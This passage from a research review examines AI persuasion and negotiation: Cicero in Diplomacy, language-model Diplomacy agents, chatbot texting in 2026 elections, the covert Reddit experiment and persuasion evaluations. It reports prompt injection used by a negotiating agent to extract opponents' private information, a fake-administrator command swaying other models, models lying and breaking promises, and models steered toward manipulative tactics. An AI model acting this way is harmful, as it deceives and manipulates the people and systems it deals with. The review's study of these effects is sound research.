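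One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means inserting instructions in a message to make another model do something its owner doesn't want. The agent used it to try to get its opponents to reveal private information. A person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate. High scores against other models can therefore come from exploiting security flaws, which isn't evidence that an agent can influence people.

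The money gained is also an incomplete measure of a good deal, because a program that looks only at price might negotiate a large discount on a product the buyer doesn't want. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 people to compare pairs of negotiations and choose the better one. A score that combined the buyer's savings, the reduction from the asking price and how closely the product matched the buyer's wishes predicted their choices better than profit alone (0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

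Purpose-built programs may still do well against people when bargaining is mostly an exchange of prices. Bergemann and colleagues describe an earlier system for which Green and Plunkett (2022) trained neural networks on past eBay negotiations. These programs outperformed human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. A program for eBay can learn from real sales how often people accept each kind of offer, whereas the chip program assumed they would accept any profitable one.

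None of these studies had a purpose-built program and a leading language model bargain with the same people. Such a test could also include a combination of the two. Qian and colleagues suggest pairing language models with programs that estimate the other side's values and plan ahead, much as Meta's Cicero did for the board game Diplomacy. The results suggest this could help. In the car negotiations, instructions alone didn't get Qwen to use its information about the other side, but a program could calculate the offer and the model could explain it. The benefit might be smaller for the strongest models, since GPT-5 gained little from PieArena's planning software. But that software relied on the language model's own judgement, so the result doesn't show how much a separate calculation of the best offer would add.

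## How good was Cicero at Diplomacy, and do general models match it?

Meta's Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program, and in 2022 it outscored most of its human opponents at the board game Diplomacy. A later study suggests that Cicero won mainly through planning and was less persuasive than the human players. General-purpose models can now play the full game too, but Cicero doesn't seem to have played a fair match against a leading model of 2026.

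In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power shortly before the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit is stronger when other units support it, including those of other players, so everyone needs allies. But promises aren't binding. England may offer to support a German fleet's move into Sweden, but Germany won't find out whether England meant it until both have submitted their orders.

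### How Cicero planned and talked

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters and trained it further on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games people played online.

In each turn, Cicero first predicted what the other players would do. The chip-trading program assumed that players accept any profitable offer, but Cicero began with a model that imitated human players, taking both the board and the conversation into account. It then adjusted the prediction for each player's own interests:

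predicted probability of a move ∝ probability from the imitation model × e^(value of the move to that player / λ)

A large λ keeps the prediction close to human habits, while a small one shifts it towards whatever benefits the player most. For example, suppose England has promised to withdraw its fleet, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that it will and a 20% chance that it will attack. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to England than withdrawing, the predicted chance of an attack rises to 40% when λ is 0.1 and to 65% when λ is 0.05. Cicero repeated this calculation many times, because each player's best move depends on what the others do.

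Cicero then chose the move with the highest expected value given these predictions, with a small preference for moves that fitted the messages it had sent. It had learned to value positions by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. An earlier program trained without such a penalty became superhuman at two-player versions of the game but did badly in games with several people, because it hadn't learned what human allies expect.

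Next, Cicero gave its language model an "intent": its own planned move and a move it wanted the other player to make. For the second, Cicero chose whichever of the other player's plausible moves was best for itself. The language model then wrote a message to match, such as a request for support in a particular attack. Experts judged 93% of these messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% when the language model saw neither the intent nor the board.

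Finally, filters removed bad messages. One set caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter screened for messages that contradicted the plan, and a third blocked messages likely to harm Cicero's position, such as one warning a player of an attack.

Cicero made a new plan whenever it sent or received a message. In one game, it played France and proposed a truce to England, which it was fighting. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat and withdrew its own fleet. When the researchers replaced England's reply with a hostile one, Cicero predicted an attack and struck first. When England instead demanded that Cicero also give up two defensive positions, it withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place.

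This design made Cicero's messages largely honest, because they described moves it planned to make at the time. It could still break a promise if a later message changed its plan, and it could hide an attack by not mentioning it.

### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. In a seven-player game like Diplomacy, equally good players would each average 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

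The researchers didn't tell Cicero's opponents that a particular game included an AI. No opponent exposed it as an AI, although one mentioned a suspicion after a game. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes. The time limit may also have given skilled human negotiators less chance to use their advantage.

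Cicero could sometimes change a player's mind by finding a better plan. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero played France and wanted to keep Tunis, which Turkey also wanted. Turkey refused and said its other targets were impossible to take. Cicero suggested a sequence of moves that would capture one of them, and Turkey agreed. But the league scores measured only results on the board, so we can't tell from them how often this happened or how much talking contributed to Cicero's success.

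### Planning or persuasion?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero's planning and communication separately. They first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent Cicero's normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

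When Cicero played against copies of itself, messages about moves, the most useful kind, gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages (confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero therefore didn't need to talk to do well against itself. It may still need to talk when playing with people, who might distrust a neighbour that never replies. Copies of Cicero also predict one another's moves using the same model, which may let them coordinate without words.

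The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. Cicero won 20 of them, but it had 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. The number of supply centres at the end of each game is better evidence of its skill. Cicero averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

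To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. An attempt succeeded if the other player's final orders included a suggested move that hadn't been in the original plan. The table compares how Cicero and human players did when talking to people.

| Measure | Cicero | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
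| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

Cicero and people both tried to persuade in around 8% of their messages, but Cicero was about half as persuasive. It broke commitments less often than people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. The figures for broken commitments are rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were genuine. People were also poor judges of honesty, correctly identifying just five lies in the 2,276 messages they received from one another.

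Distrust of machines may explain part of the gap in persuasion. Unlike the league's players, these participants knew that some of their opponents were AI, and they became good at telling which. On a scale where 1 means finding every copy of Cicero without wrongly accusing anyone, their average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. They also marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies (about 5% of the total), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2%).

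Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "knows what moves to make" but "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". In contrast, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Markus Zijlstra, a member of the Cicero team, saw Cicero learn to exploit features of the negotiation phase. Even so, Cicero is weak evidence that specialised training makes a system persuasive, and better evidence that a system can beat people at a negotiation game while persuading them less often than they persuade one another.

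### Language models on the same board

Several groups have since tried to build Diplomacy players without some or all of Cicero's components. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gave general-purpose models such as GPT-4 a memory of past games. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a small language model to choose moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets any language model play. None of the three tested its players against people.

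| Project | Preparation for the game | Talk allowed | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richelieu | Memory of games against itself | Yes | Programs including Cicero |
| DipLLM | Fine-tuning on Diplomacy moves | No | Cicero and older programs |
| Duffy and colleagues | Instructions only | Yes | Other language models |

The closest thing to a contest between a general-purpose model and Cicero in the full game is a test of Richelieu, an agent built on a general-purpose model. Before each negotiation, Richelieu identifies its allies and enemies, sets a goal and retrieves similar situations from its memory. It then assesses whether the other player is lying and whether to lie itself. Guan and colleagues report that it outperformed Cicero without using any records of human games. But Cicero was trained to predict and talk to people, so this result doesn't show that Richelieu would do better than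 Cicero in a league of human players.

DipLLM's results also raise doubts about how well a model can play from instructions alone. Xu and colleagues built an agent with Richelieu's prompting techniques and tested it in games without negotiation, where it did so badly that they left it out of their main comparison. Richelieu itself may have depended on negotiation or memory, or the two groups may have used models of different strength.

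DipLLM is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. A player with many units can have more than 10^64 possible combinations of orders, so DipLLM chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking the earlier choices into account. Its training data came from an older Diplomacy program and a search method related to Cicero's. The researchers estimate that it needed 1.5% as much data as Cicero.

The researchers scored players by squaring their supply centres:

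score = (own centres)² / sum of every player's (centres)²

A player with 10 centres facing six players with 4 each would score 100 / (100 + 96), or 51%. In games among several programs, where neither DipLLM nor Cicero used extra search during play, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. When a single DipLLM faced six copies of Cicero that did use search, it still won more than one game in seven, the share expected of an equal player.

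The specialised training was essential. Against six copies of the older program, the language model, choosing orders one unit at a time, scored 9.9% without fine-tuning and 29.4% with it. General pre-training also helped. When the researchers fine-tuned both DipLLM and the older program on the same new games, DipLLM started behind but overtook it after only 100 games. DipLLM is therefore a good example of general ability reducing the amount of specialised training needed, though it only chooses moves and can't negotiate.

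Duffy and colleagues' software tests models that have had no special training in Diplomacy. It describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and gives players three rounds of messages each turn. This solved a problem identified in *SPIN-Bench* (2025), which found that only three of the models it tested could finish even a simple one-player version of the game.

Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The score combined years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest (41.2), and the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, scored lowest (29.4). Scores tended to rise with a model's rating as a chatbot (a correlation of 0.65), so general ability helps in Diplomacy. But because the opponents were all copies of a small model, the scores are weak evidence of how these models would do against Cicero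 or a good human player.

Prompting also affected how well the models played. They often wasted turns by ordering units to stay where they were. Instructing Devstral-Small to play aggressively, and giving it examples, raised its wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten.

Negotiation didn't clearly help the strongest model, o3. It beat the model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, a lead that could easily be chance. Other players stayed friendly to o3 even as it grew powerful, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 may have held back from attacking them.

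The models also broke many of their promises, from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, since the models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another unit and often got support orders wrong.

In a separate persuasion test, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all controlled by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A command from a fake administrator moved the other players' attitudes more than twice as far as the best ordinary strategy did, but people would be unlikely to obey such a command.

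Evidence about the models of late 2026 comes from a different game. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had AI models play only one another at Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret team must hide its leader while everyone else tries to identify them. He found that the models could coordinate elaborate bluffs and expose them, but were still limited in long-term strategy.

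### What a fair match would need

A fair match would put Cicero, a leading general-purpose model and five people in the same game, with negotiation allowed. The game would include only one copy of each system, because several copies might coordinate in ways that people can't. Players would have to switch powers between games, since the advantage of playing France could otherwise hide the difference between the systems. Everyone would need the same time to negotiate, and the general-purpose model would need well-tested instructions. The people could be told that two of the players were AI, but not which two.

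The match should measure persuasion as well as victories. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies of language models in the game focus on final results and neglect the negotiation. Asking people for their plans before each round of talks, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did, would show which system changed those plans more often.

A third competitor could use Cicero's planner to choose moves and the general-purpose model to write the messages. If it won more often than Cicero, better communication would be the likely reason. If it also beat the general-purpose model playing alone, the planner would still be helping.

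Such a match would be expensive but feasible. If one system won 25% of games and the other 15%, researchers would need about 300 games for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid each person at least $70 per game. At that minimum, paying five people in each of 300 games would cost about $105,000. Detecting a gap as small as DipLLM's lead over Cicero (22.3% of games won against 20.5%) would take more than 10,000 games.

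## Do laboratory effects carry over to elections and online campaigns?

Researchers paid people to talk to the chatbots that out-persuaded champion debaters, but campaigns have to find their own audience. When some campaigns used chatbots to text voters in 2026, only about one or two in a hundred replied, so even a large effect on each of them would have changed average opinion very little. Feeds and ad systems already have an audience, but each post or ad has only a small effect each time someone sees it. A chatbot that people open by choice might have both a large audience and a large effect.

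### Reach multiplied by effect

The total influence of a campaign is roughly a product:

total influence = people reached × share who engage × average shift × share of the shift that lasts

If a campaign's chatbot texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply, it has 1,700 conversations. In the contest with expert humans, frontier models moved people by an average of 12.9 points. If each conversation had that effect, the average across all the voters texted would be about 0.22 points. Only 1.9 of those 12.9 points remained five to ten months after the experiments, which would reduce the average to about 0.03 points.

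This calculation assumes, probably generously, that voters who reply to a text resemble paid participants in an experiment. The participants typically chatted for 14 minutes, while many voters may send one line and stop. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting firm Vector Political, told NPR that 10% to 20% of people who reply go on to exchange ten or more texts (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). If those people move by 12.9 points and the others don't move at all, the average falls to between 0.02 and 0.04 points, even on the day of the conversation.

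The calculation could also be too low because it leaves out any effect on people who read the text without replying. Ordinary texts without a chatbot raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people texted, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. Voters may also have weaker views about a little-known judge than about the policies in the experiments, which would make them easier to persuade.

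### Few voters reply

The 1.7% comes from Tadepalli, who attributes it to one campaign's figures in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Other campaigns and companies have given their own figures.

In the largest documented case, a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot in April 2026 to support Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The group told reporters that it had texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided and that over 10,000 (about 0.9%) had replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Two software companies, aKillion and Subtext, reported a 2% response to nearly 71,000 texts in another campaign, according to CMOtech.

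Santalucia's figures are harder to reconcile. He said 5% to 10% of people respond, but also that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per 100 texts. These could both be true if the firm texts each person several times, or if most replies are too short to count as conversations.

| Source of the figure | Reply rate | Average shift per voter texted, if repliers move 12.9 points |
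|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, from its totals | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Defend Our Courts | 0.9% | 0.12 |
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | 1.7% | 0.22 |
| aKillion and Subtext | 2% | 0.26 |
| Vector Political, as stated | 5% to 10% | 0.65 to 1.29 |

All these numbers come from campaigns or software vendors, and the vendors have a reason to choose flattering ones. Even the highest rate gives an average effect of only 1.3 points, about a tenth of the laboratory effect.

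In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving of 25% to 52% is useful but small, given that the model makes the conversation itself almost free, because the campaign must still pay to reach people.

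Tadepalli adds that people who sign up for experiments may not hold their views very strongly, and that they treat the AI as a trusted source. A voter who receives an unexpected text has less reason to trust it. In California and North Dakota, campaigns must also say in the first message that a virtual assistant is writing, whereas participants in the expert contest weren't told whether their partner was human.

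Some campaigns aren't mainly trying to persuade. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he saw the chatbot as another way to make people feel "seen and listened to". A few thousand replies may be enough for a campaign that wants to learn what worries voters.

### AI-made ads in the midterms

Campaigns spent far more on AI-made advertisements, which don't need a reply. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) attributes the $187 million total to the fact-checking site Poynter, while Tadepalli credits the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. The group's earlier release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), explains how it counts. Its staff search for ads with an AI disclaimer, follow news reports about AI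 ads, and look for AI-made images in the ads they already track. They then add up the estimated spending on each ad.

The group had found 33 such ads by May, backed by about $20 million, and 164 by early September, backed by just under $80 million. By mid-October the total was more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 elections (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). All these totals are too low, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and 69% of the ads found by September didn't have one.

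Republicans were responsible for most of this. Deck puts their share at 90% of the ads, and Tadepalli puts it at about 90% of the spending. The two measures were close in September, at 80% and 83%, so the difference doesn't affect his argument.

The AI-generated ads had no obvious electoral benefit. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes (fake videos of real people), won the Senate race in Texas. After the party's losses, Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes Californian candidates who appeared in their own AI-made ads and lost. Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman, and Steve Hilton,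 who ran for governor, appeared as a gladiator.

These ads are weak evidence about AI's ability to argue with people, which is how it beat the debaters. Voters can't ask a video questions, and a general-purpose model may have had no part in choosing the video's argument. Most of the spending the Wesleyan group counted probably paid for showing the ads, which would cost the same for an ad made with actors. The midterms were therefore much more a test of whether AI can make effective political videos than of whether it can argue with voters.

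Surveys of reactions to AI ads don't show whether the ads influence voters either. In an October poll, 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). But a voter can be fooled by a fake video without changing her vote, or be affected by one she knows is fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad may leave negative feelings even in people who know the video is synthetic.

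### Why election results can't settle it

Tadepalli also argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans, who used them most, should have done better than their polls, because the polls would have missed some of their late gains. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, a figure he takes from *The Washington Post*.

This is good evidence against a very large effect, since AI ads clearly didn't give Republicans a late swing big enough to outweigh everything else. But the result is also consistent with a small benefit, no effect, or even harm to the party. If AI ads gained the Republicans half a point while voters' anger about prices lost them five, they would still lose badly. Much of any gain from the ads would also have shown up in the polls before election day, since campaigns had already spent nearly $80 million on the ads by early September.

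If the election results show that the AI ads failed, they show equally well that the Republicans' ordinary ads failed. Between 28 September and 11 October, sponsors spent $267 million on ads supporting Republicans in Senate races and $196 million on ads supporting Democrats (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). Democrats also campaigned against the AI ads. One of Talarico's spots had a disclaimer that humans had made it, and in another he walked past television sets showing the Republican attacks. The fakes may have influenced the vote, but against Republicans, by giving him something to attack.

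In Wisconsin's election, Taylor, the candidate the chatbot supported, won. By Tadepalli's reasoning, this would count as evidence for AI persuasion, but about 99% of the voters who received the texts never replied, and the race was lopsided anyway.

A randomised test would be much better evidence, and its design would matter enormously. A standard rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is:

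people needed per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points. A campaign that compared everyone it texted with a group it left alone would need survey answers from about 300,000 people in each group to detect the expected difference of 0.22 points. It could instead wait for people to reply, then randomly assign half of them to the persuasive chatbot and half to a chatbot on a neutral topic. If the laboratory effect of 12.9 points held, about 87 people per group would be enough. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the campaign would have to text about 10,000 voters, or 100,000 if one replier in ten completed the survey.

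Campaigns could run such a test cheaply, but they have little reason to publish it. Santalucia told NPR that clients want to protect their "secret sauce" and are unsure how the public will react. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that researchers who collected examples of AI in elections received very few from political consultants and have lost access to large-scale data on what people see on social media. The lack of evidence that AI swayed voters therefore partly reflects a lack of measurement.

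### Influence operations without an audience

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than most campaigns, and some have used ChatGPT. OpenAI has published reports on such operations since 2024. Its first report covered five, some of which had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli notes that none of the five scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

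These operations failed because almost nobody read the text, which made the share who engage in the calculation above very small. Better arguments wouldn't have helped much, so the failures are weak evidence of how persuasive the text was.

The sample is also biased because OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and operations that avoided detection may have been better run in other ways too. The five operations in the first report used models from 2024 or earlier, mainly to produce posts rather than to hold conversations.

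In Tadepalli's more recent example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against US controls on chip exports. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind. A single post from an unknown account does seem unlikely to do so, but nobody appears to have measured the effect. Hundreds of accounts might also make an opinion look more popular than it is, even if their arguments persuade no one.

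### The covert experiment on Reddit

One test put a general-purpose model in front of people who hadn't signed up for an experiment. In research revealed in 2025, a team from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can publicly credit a reply that changed their mind. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds.

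Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, compares this result with an earlier OpenAI test. In that test, contractors rated written arguments of the kind people post on the forum and placed the same model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile of human writers. If persuasive ability follows a bell curve, the two results differ by about 1.3 standard deviations. Linch takes this gap as a sign that experiments may understate what models can do, since researchers face practical and ethical limits that a real manipulator would ignore.

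But better elicitation is only one possible explanation. OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments, while the people on Reddit reported whether they had changed their own minds. The human writers also differed. Many Reddit users answer casually, so a high rank among them doesn't show that the model would beat people trying hard to persuade.

The accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part, and some presumably answered these stories in good faith. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. The deception was unethical, and it also weakens the experiment as evidence about argument, because an invented personal experience may persuade people when the same reasoning without it would not.

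Linch argues that these unfair methods make the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would lie too. That is true of the tactics, but the audience was as favourable as a paid one, since everyone who posts on the forum has asked to hear the other side. The experiment therefore supports the sceptics' explanation, but it also shows that a model can change minds outside the laboratory, on a real platform, when people are already willing to read what it writes.

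Forethought's overall assessment is also closer to the sceptics' than it first appears. Linch's best guess is that AI is currently between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, which he defines broadly to include getting attention. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rating, but he gives more weight to how little visible influence AI has had in the world.

Linch's rating and the laboratory results can both be right. A system might be better than any debater once a conversation starts but worse than an ordinary canvasser at starting one. The laboratory results are more useful for judging what AI could do with a better channel, while the reply rate is more useful for predicting what it will do through unexpected text messages.

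### Systems that already have attention

People open social media apps to see posts, so a feed-ranking algorithm doesn't need to start a conversation, and nearly everyone it reaches engages with something it has chosen. To match the texting campaign's average of 0.22 points, a feed seen by the same 100,000 voters would have to move each of them by only 0.22 points.

Social media feeds may well have a larger effect than that on some users. Switching on X's algorithmic feed moved political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations over seven weeks, which would be 3.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 30. That result applies only to people who had previously chosen the chronological feed, and it is based on an index of attitudes rather than agreement with a single proposal. Still, a feed algorithm, which makes no arguments, could plausibly change average opinion more than a chatbot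 that usually persuades people but rarely argues with them.

Each post has a tiny effect, but people see the feed every day, so it can renew an effect before it fades. A texting campaign has to win people's attention again for every new conversation, and each extra text risks annoying them. Josh Justice, chief executive of the texting company Peerly, told NPR that texts appeal to campaigns because they don't compete with an algorithm for attention, and because on social media the platform owns the relationship with the voter.

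Ad systems also reach large numbers of people, but people can ignore each ad or give it only a few seconds of attention. Removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

Tadepalli deliberately leaves this kind of influence out of his argument. He asks whether AI can persuade by communicating directly, and mentions manipulated recommendations as a separate possibility. His finding that AI persuasion is missing from the real world therefore doesn't apply to feed-ranking algorithms.

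### When the chatbot is the channel

The sceptics' argument depends on chatbots having to interrupt people, so it is much weaker when people open the chatbot themselves. A June 2026 Pew survey, cited in States United's *AI and Elections*, found that about half of US adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter use them daily. About four in ten adults use them to look for information.

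Fewer people use chatbots for politics. In a May 2026 survey by the polling firm Change Research, 15% of respondents said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 53% for social media, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that chatbots receive an estimated 650,000 questions about politics each week. A public relations firm aligned with the Democrats commissioned that estimate, and such firms can profit from campaigns' worries about AI. But even a tenth of that, 65,000 questions a week, would exceed the number of conversations Vector Political reported across all its campaigns in the first half of 2026.

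Some users ask for a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop Pratt from becoming mayor and asked Anthropic's Claude how to vote. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. The voter already had a goal and was asking for tactics, so this is closer to advice than to persuasion. But an undecided voter would rarely be as receptive to a campaign's text.

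If 15% of 100,000 voters ask a chatbot about the candidates, an average shift of 1.5 points among them would match the texting campaign's 0.22-point effect across the whole group. That shift is about an eighth of the persuasive effect that frontier models had in the laboratory. This assumes that the chatbot's answers all favour the same side. An assistant that helps each user follow their own preferences might change many votes but leave the totals almost unchanged.

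A small effect on each user can add up to a large total for a company with a worldwide audience. Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot, a tenth of them discuss a political issue with it, and a slight slant in its answers moves each of those people by one point. At 0.22 points per voter texted, a campaign would have to text more than 136 million people to match that total of 30 million points. A one-point shift would also be hard for any user to notice.

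These studies contain no evidence that a major chatbot has such a slant by design. A company that introduced one would take a serious commercial and legal risk, and users who noticed could switch to a competitor. But a slant can also arise unintentionally, as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did.

Outsiders can also try to influence what chatbots say. The research reported by NOTUS used Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign to study how Democrats might adapt to voters who get their information from chatbots. A campaign that changed what a popular chatbot told people about its candidate would reach an attentive audience without sending text messages.

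## Should evaluators test the model, a tuned version or the deployed system?

Most experiments on persuasive AI take a model as its developer released it and prompt it to persuade. But a campaigner could train the same model further, and a company could put it in an app that remembers its users and learns from their reactions. Either change could make the model more influential, so a reassuring result for the released model doesn't rule out risks from the tuned version or the app.

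Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot, and evaluators want to know how much it could influence opinion on a proposed tax. They could have the model argue with volunteers in its release version and measure how much their opinions change. They could first train the model on conversations that changed people's minds, then run the same experiment. Or they could follow users of the finished app for several weeks, with its memory, notifications and learning from user ratings switched on.

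| What evaluators test | What the test can detect | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released model | Persuasion with ordinary instructions; how often the model uses manipulative tactics | Gains from further training; effects of an audience and repeated contact | Hundreds or thousands of participants per topic; far less with simulated users |
| A version tuned for influence | What a determined misuser might achieve | Better training methods; whether the misuser could find an audience | Conversation data, training and a larger experiment; a new persuader that someone could steal |
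| The deployed product | The combined effect of the model, its data, its channel and its feedback loop | What other operators could do with the model; effects that spread to people outside the test | The company's help or consenting users, large groups, and weeks or months |

The right choice depends partly on who might cause the harm. Testing a tuned version matters most for open models, because anyone can download and retrain them. For an assistant with a billion users, the developer's decisions may matter more, as they did when OpenAI's April 2025 update made its assistant flatter users. A feed ranker needs to be tested as part of the whole product, because it writes nothing and can't influence anyone without posts and readers.

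### A test in three domains and three countries

Google DeepMind's March 2026 study is one of the broadest tests of a released model. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India, and gave each person a task in public policy, finance or health.

In the policy task, participants considered a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition, and could then sign a petition or donate part of a small bonus to a charity. In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake bonus money on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects or uncertainties, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers invented the funds, supplements and charities.

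About a third of the participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. With "explicit steering", the model was told to use manipulative tactics. With "non-explicit steering", it had the same kind of goal but wasn't told to use such tactics, and was told not to deceive people or invent information.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. In finance, 99 of 588 people who had started out neutral or on the favoured side moved much further towards it after reading the cards, so the odds were 99 to 489, or 0.20. With explicit steering, 316 of 644 did so, so the odds were 316 to 328, or 0.96. Dividing 0.96 by 0.20 gives an odds ratio of about 4.8. The share who moved rose from 17% to 49%, so an odds ratio of 4.8 here means people were about three times as likely to move.

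| Outcome | Type of steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew much stronger | Explicit | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Switched sides | Explicit | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Explicit | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
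| Committed money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards, and a figure below 1 means the chatbot did worse than they did. Success in one domain poorly predicted success in another. The chatbot changed beliefs most in finance. In health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's views less often than the cards did.

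Part of this variation comes from the cards. Among people who started on the other side, the explicitly steered model persuaded 65% to switch in finance, 55% in health and about 49% in policy. Its odds ratio was still lower in health than in policy because the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, persuaded 46% on their own, compared with 31% for the policy cards. The model's safety training may also have held it back in health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

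A model that manipulates more often (higher propensity) doesn't necessarily change more minds (higher efficacy). In the policy conversations, an AI judge checked for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, and found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Explicit steering did produce significant gains on one measure in finance and two in health, so the tactics, or something else in those instructions, may sometimes help.

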